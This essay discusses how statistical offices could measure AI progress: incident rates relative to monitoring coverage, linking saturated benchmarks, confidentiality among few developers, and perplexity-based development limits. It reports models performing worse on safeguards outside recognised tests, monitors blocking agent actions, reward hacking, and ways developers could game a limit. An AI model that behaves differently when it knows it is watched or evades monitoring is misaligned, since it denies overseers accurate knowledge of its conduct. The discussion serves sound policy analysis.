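Statistics on capability would need frequent releases. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete grows by more than half between quarterly releases. The first figures would be rough. British statistical offices label such series "official statistics in development" so that users know the method may change.

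Incident counts are hard to interpret without figures for how much work the agents did and how much of it developers monitored. Suppose developer A reports 12 incidents in 40 million agent-hours and monitors a quarter of those hours, while developer B reports six in 5 million and monitors all of them. A has 0.3 incidents per million agent-hours and B has 1.2, but both have 1.2 per million monitored hours. A statistical office should publish monitoring coverage next to the count, because otherwise a developer could look safer by monitoring less.

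Developers already have some of the data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes public measures of AI-led research, oversight of agents and the use of computing power. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives the company's first figures. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions, and monitors blocked one in 47,000 of them, or at least 21,000. Safety work used 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development during one week in July.

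Anthropic chose that week, and another week might have given a different share. The US survey used to calculate the unemployment rate avoids this problem by asking about the week that includes the 12th in nearly every month. An AI survey could also fix its week in advance, or choose one at random and tell developers only afterwards.

Anthropic also reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that "leads" means the model can do most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Another developer might count only unsupervised tasks and report 5% for the same work. Statistical offices have standard classifications of jobs and industries, and they would need one for automation. The Epoch AI scale on which Anthropic based its measure would be a reasonable place to start.

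Computing power is easier to define, and legislators need figures on it because they use it to decide which models to regulate. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB-53. If developers keep finding ways to reach the same capabilities with less computing power, a new company could reach the frontier without crossing that threshold. Regular statistics would let legislators notice the trend in time to change the law. Epoch AI combines capability scores with computing power to estimate how much progress comes from bigger training runs and how much from better software. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments require developers to report their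 hardware stockpiles, capabilities and incidents.

Safeguards may be the hardest to measure, because models behave differently when they recognise a test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which two OpenAI researchers compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real programming sessions. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Many had misidentified what it measured, taking it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions, for example. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only roughly, but gaps this large mean that a test score can't be used as the failure rate in real use. To measure that rate, an office would need samples from developers' logs, with customers' details removed.

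### When a test wears out

When Epoch AI introduced the hardest tier of its FrontierMath problems in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. By September 2026 a model had scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it no longer separated the best models. An official statistical series based on that tier would have been useful for comparing the best models for only 14 months.

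METR has had a milder form of the same problem. In early 2026 it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

When a shop stops selling an item, price statisticians compare the prices of the old item and its replacement in the same month, and use the ratio between them to continue the series. An AI series can switch tests in the same way if some models are tested on both.

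Odds, the number of passes for each failure, work better for this than percentages, which stop at 100. A score of 80% means odds of 4. Suppose three models take an old test and a harder new one.

| Model | Old test | New test | Old odds ÷ new odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% (odds 4) | 20% (odds 0.25) | 16 |
| B | 90% (odds 9) | 40% (odds 0.67) | 13.5 |
| C | 95% (odds 19) | 50% (odds 1) | 19 |

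The geometric mean of the three ratios is

(16 × 13.5 × 19)^(1/3) ≈ 16

so a model's odds on the old test are about 16 times its odds on the new one. A later model, D, scores 80% on the new test and never takes the old one. Its odds on the old scale are 4 × 16 = 64, equivalent to a score of about 98.5%. On the old test, the step from C's 95% to D's 98.5% would have looked small. In fact D's odds are more than three times C's.

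The three ratios differ, so the link is uncertain. With B's ratio alone, D's odds would be 54, and with C's they would be 76. Errors also build up as one test replaces another. If each link is off by 10%, the series will be off by about 22% after five links if the errors are independent, and by 61% if they are all in the same direction.

The office has to introduce the new test while models still fail parts of the old one, because a model that passes everything has infinite odds and can't be used to link the two. It also has to keep using the older models, so developers would need to keep them available after withdrawing them from sale. Both tests must measure the same skill. If the old test asks for short programs and the new one for attacks on company networks, the calculation still produces a number, but it doesn't measure progress in either skill.

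Epoch AI's index links tests with a more elaborate version of this method. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so no model has to take every test, according to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. METR instead combined three sets of tasks by timing how long people took to complete them, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. A legislator can understand human time, but measuring it becomes expensive once tasks take weeks, because experts have to be paid to do them.

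### Five firms are hard to hide

A statistical office that surveys only five developers can easily break its promise of confidentiality by publishing a total. If four of them have already published their own figures, anyone can subtract those from the total to find the fifth developer's.

A published total can reveal too much about one developer even when nobody else publishes. Suppose five developers use 55, 38, 4, 2 and 1 units of computing power for research, and the office publishes the total of 100. The second-largest developer can subtract its own 38 and learn that the largest uses at most 62, which is within 13% of the true figure of 55. Many offices withhold a total that would let the second-largest firm estimate the largest firm's figure this closely. If the rule required a margin of at least 15%, the office could not publish this total.

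The office could publish a range, such as "between 80 and 120 units", or only the change since the previous year. It could delay publication until the figures would no longer help a rival, or combine them with those of other countries. It could also ask each developer for permission to publish, as American offices sometimes do in industries with few firms. But then a single developer could block publication of the total, and those with the worst figures would have the most reason to refuse.

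Totals compiled from confidential data would still release some information that is now hidden. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. An average rounded to the nearest half, such as "AI has made research at the main developers about 1.5 times as fast", would show the public how quickly the field was changing and give rivals much less help than the underlying evidence would.

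A hospital choosing between two models needs results for each named model, like the road safety agency's star ratings for cars, rather than statistical totals. A testing body can publish such results because it tests the models itself and doesn't need developers' confidential answers. It should be separate from the statistical office, because developers may otherwise suspect that their survey answers will influence which models get tested.

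### When a measure becomes a limit

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measure that the company had used internally for years. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers would not cross a limit until they reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Sam Altman supported the idea, according to bdnews24's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that the first threshold focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model (Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)).

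A model predicts text one token at a time. Its log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower score means better predictions. On a collection of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token. A 2026 model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics scored about 0.76, or 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

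Perplexity is attractive as a statistic because, unlike FrontierMath, it has no top score that models have reached, and it covered everything from GPT-3.5 to the models of late 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) used OpenAI's figures for METR and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take more than two and a half years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

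The cause of the change is disputed. Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and to a lesser extent to AI's own contributions. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the fast rate may not last. TheZvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the collection of test code is small, and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can alter the score by itself. A statistical office could remove the token problem by measuring loss per character instead of per token.

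Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own figures. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss ignores reinforcement learning, which comes later in a model's training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison with Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

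| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the limit would also give developers a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. A badly designed reward can teach a model to seek a high score instead of doing its task.

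A limit also gives developers a reason to make their models look worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes an extreme case. A very capable model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, so it would pass any limit. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Developers could also discover better training methods, hold them back, and then advance very quickly once the limit ended. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would gain some time and later versions could fix its flaws.

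Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability benchmarks, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and figures on how much AI speeds up research. He would add embedded auditors and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor. A developer would find it harder to distort all of these measures at once, though someone would have to decide what to do when the results conflicted.

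A statistical office could publish perplexity figures but couldn't use them to enforce a limit. CIPSEA, the US law protecting confidential statistical data, forbids using a firm's confidential answers against it, and developers would stop answering candidly if a bad figure could halt their next model. A regulator or auditor enforcing a limit would have to collect its own measurements, preferably on secret text written after the model's training ended.
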